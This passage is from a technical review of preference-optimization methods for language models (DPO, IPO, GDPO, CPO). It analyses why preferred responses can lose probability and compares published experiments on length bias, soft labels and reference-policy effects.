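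Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, every response has two tokens, and an annotator preferred "a b" to "a c". Training raises b and lowers c by equal amounts and leaves the score of a unchanged. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy changes as follows:

| Log-ratio gap h | Probability of "a b" (preferred) | Probability of "a c" (rejected) | Probability of "b b" (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
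| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.0005 | 0.84 |
| 13.9 | 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.998 |

The preferred response gains probability at first and then loses it to "b b", a response no annotator saw. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises during training, and that the bound falls at every step if more than one token appears a different number of times in the two responses. The probability itself can still rise for a while, as it does here.

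Neither explanation of why the log-ratio gap diverges accounts for the fall in the preferred response's probability, because the fall happens at finite gaps. In this example, IPO's squared loss would not prevent it. At β = 0.1, IPO's target for a pair labelled once is a gap of 5, where the preferred response is already less probable than at the start. More labels would not prevent it either. If eight of ten annotators preferred "a b", DPO's optimal gap would be 13.9, and the preferred response would have a probability of 0.001.

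The effect in the example occurs because b has the same probability in both positions. A language model can make b more likely after a without making it more likely at the start of a response, so it need not show this effect. But it shares parameters between contexts, which may produce a weaker version.

According to the analysis, the preferred response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar. Training long enough to fit pairs with very different responses can therefore lower the preferred response's probability in pairs with similar ones, and early stopping has to trade off the two. Hu and colleagues describe a related observation by Pal and colleagues, that DPO loses accuracy on pairs whose responses differ by only a few edits. To address this, Pal and colleagues' 2024 method, Smaug, adds a term to DPO's loss function that keeps the preferred response's probability high.

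Fisch and colleagues also tested their forward KL penalty on a language model. It kept the policy closer to the reference and reduced the fall in probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, although they computed the penalty on other samples. The test does not show whether these effects came from the finite gap or from protecting the reference policy's responses.

### Experiments from 2024

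Over-optimization also happens with losses that have a finite optimum. In the 2024 summarization experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, win rates for IPO and SLiC rose and then fell, as DPO's did. The early peaks under a weak penalty came before the model had seen any pair twice, so repeated training on individual labels can't explain the decline that followed. Choosing β or the stopping point well could reduce the decline, but the comparison suggests that a finite optimum is not enough to prevent it.

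Fisch and colleagues tested whether reward models could make training more robust to biased data. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences between summaries and used it to relabel the pairs. From these they selected training sets of 30,000 pairs at seven levels of length bias, with the longer summary winning between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent in the full relabelled data. The policies started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, and trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, or about five passes over the data. The researchers used the oracle to score the trained policies' summaries.

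Every method improved on the reference policy at every level of bias. When longer summaries won half the time or less, all the methods that distilled a reward model into the policy beat both DPO and IPO, and an ensemble of five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60 per cent of the time, distilling a single reward model did best. These differences were significant at the 1 per cent level.

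Divergence does not seem to have been the main problem. IPO and pessimistic DPO both have finite optima, so they should have largely solved it, but IPO did worse than the distilled policies and pessimistic DPO did no better than them. The reward models seem to have done more than keep the gap finite. They may have been less sensitive to length. The ensemble had an advantage here because Fisch and colleagues trained its members on subsets with different length biases, which in effect built prior knowledge of the bias into the method.

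A poor choice of β is an unlikely explanation. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100 for the DPO variants and a similar range for IPO. The best value changed with the length bias, so β still affected these policies, as it can when training stops before the optimum. They also used validation data to choose which model to keep, which may have hidden overfitting later in training. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of single labels, because if the oracle always chose the summary with the higher score, as seems likely, a second label from it would have matched the first.

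The differences between the ensemble and DPO were small on Anthropic's helpfulness data with no added bias. Gemini 1.0 Ultra rated the ensemble's answers above the reference policy's in 65.8 per cent of comparisons, and DPO's in 64.2 per cent. In a direct comparison, the ensemble won 49.7 per cent and DPO 46.9 per cent, with the rest tied.

Changing the labels is a more direct test of the single-label explanation. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* replaced binary labels with preference probabilities from PaLM 2-L, a larger Google model, on Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and a planning task. The researchers also built datasets in which many of the probabilities lay between 0.7 and 0.9.

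Models trained with soft labels and geometric averaging (GDPO) gave better responses than models trained with binary labels, which supports the view that labels of 0 and 1 discard useful information. But conservative DPO did poorly when most labels were moderately confident, even though its loss has a finite optimum that matches each soft label. GDPO, which has no finite optimum on those labels, did better. Accurate preference probabilities therefore did not ensure good text, which the paper calls an objective mismatch.

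Tuning may also have contributed to this result. GDPO's loss shrinks the gradient on disputed pairs, and the researchers compensated with a larger β than they used for DPO. Conservative DPO might have done better with a smaller β. The soft labels came from a language model, so they may not match the share of people who would prefer each response.

### When the reference policy favours the rejected response

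A policy can also make the wrong response more probable because it has stayed too close to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy makes y_l 100 times as probable as y_w, while 80 per cent of annotators prefer y_w. At β = 0.5, the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of y_w by 16, so y_l is still about six times as probable. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about a million, which makes y_w far more probable than y_l.

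Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches RLHF only if RLHF's best policy gives y_w a higher probability than y_l for every pair. This condition is too strong, because with unlimited labels and a correct Bradley–Terry model, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF even when that optimum gives y_l the higher probability. In an appendix, they accept that the algebra behind DPO holds in this case. They then contrast RLHF's finite optimum with an infinite one for DPO, but DPO's optimum is infinite only if the labels on the pair are unanimous.

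A larger gap would help here. With one label for y_w, DPO would eventually favour y_w however strongly the reference policy opposed it, whereas IPO at β = 0.5 stops after multiplying the odds by only 2.7. A loss with no finite optimum can therefore correct a bad reference policy that a loss with a finite optimum leaves in place.

Training may stop before DPO gets that far. Yang and colleagues point out that the gradient weakens as the policy approaches even odds between the two responses. Each pair's weight in the gradient starts at half its maximum, whatever the reference policy. If the reference policy's log-odds are −46.7 and β is 0.1, the weight has fallen to about a fiftieth of its starting value by the time the policy reaches even odds.

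They report that 45.5 per cent of training pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The log-odds of the reference policy had a standard deviation of 46.7 across pairs, while the rewards shifted them by only 0.20 on average. That shift corresponds to an average reward gap of 0.02 and a preference probability of 0.505, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. If every pair had p* = 0.8, the shift would be 13.9, and about a third of the pairs would violate the condition, assuming roughly normal log-odds. Some of these violations may also be due to response length, since longer responses usually have lower total probability.

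Yang and colleagues tested DPO with a corrupted reference policy, which they made by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data. They then ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to users' questions, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 per cent. They conclude that more corruption makes DPO worse, but the win rate rose slightly between 30 and 40 per cent. The amount of preference data also shrank as corruption increased, and there is no DPO result for an uncorrupted reference policy with the same judge.

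Their method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a margin inside DPO's logistic function. It scored 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 per cent in the same test. In a separate comparison, replacing the reference policy's negative log-odds with zero gave 23.9 per cent, while CPO scored 34.0. That replacement directly addresses the supposed failure, so CPO's advantage probably has another cause as well.

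With the ordinary reference policy and an earlier judge, Yang and colleagues compared several losses on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder questions:

| Method | Finite optimum on one label? | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate, % | Arena-Hard win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| SLiC | yes | 15.1 | 22.9 |
| IPO | yes | 20.4 | 26.9 |
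| DPO | no | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| CPO | no | 26.6 | 32.6 |

The two losses without a finite optimum did best. On Arena-Hard the 90 per cent intervals for DPO and IPO overlap, and since the same β restrains the two policies by different amounts, tuning could account for some of the difference. Even so, the ranking is the reverse of what we would expect if divergence were the main limit on quality. It also differs from the T5 experiment, where the squared loss did better over a long run.
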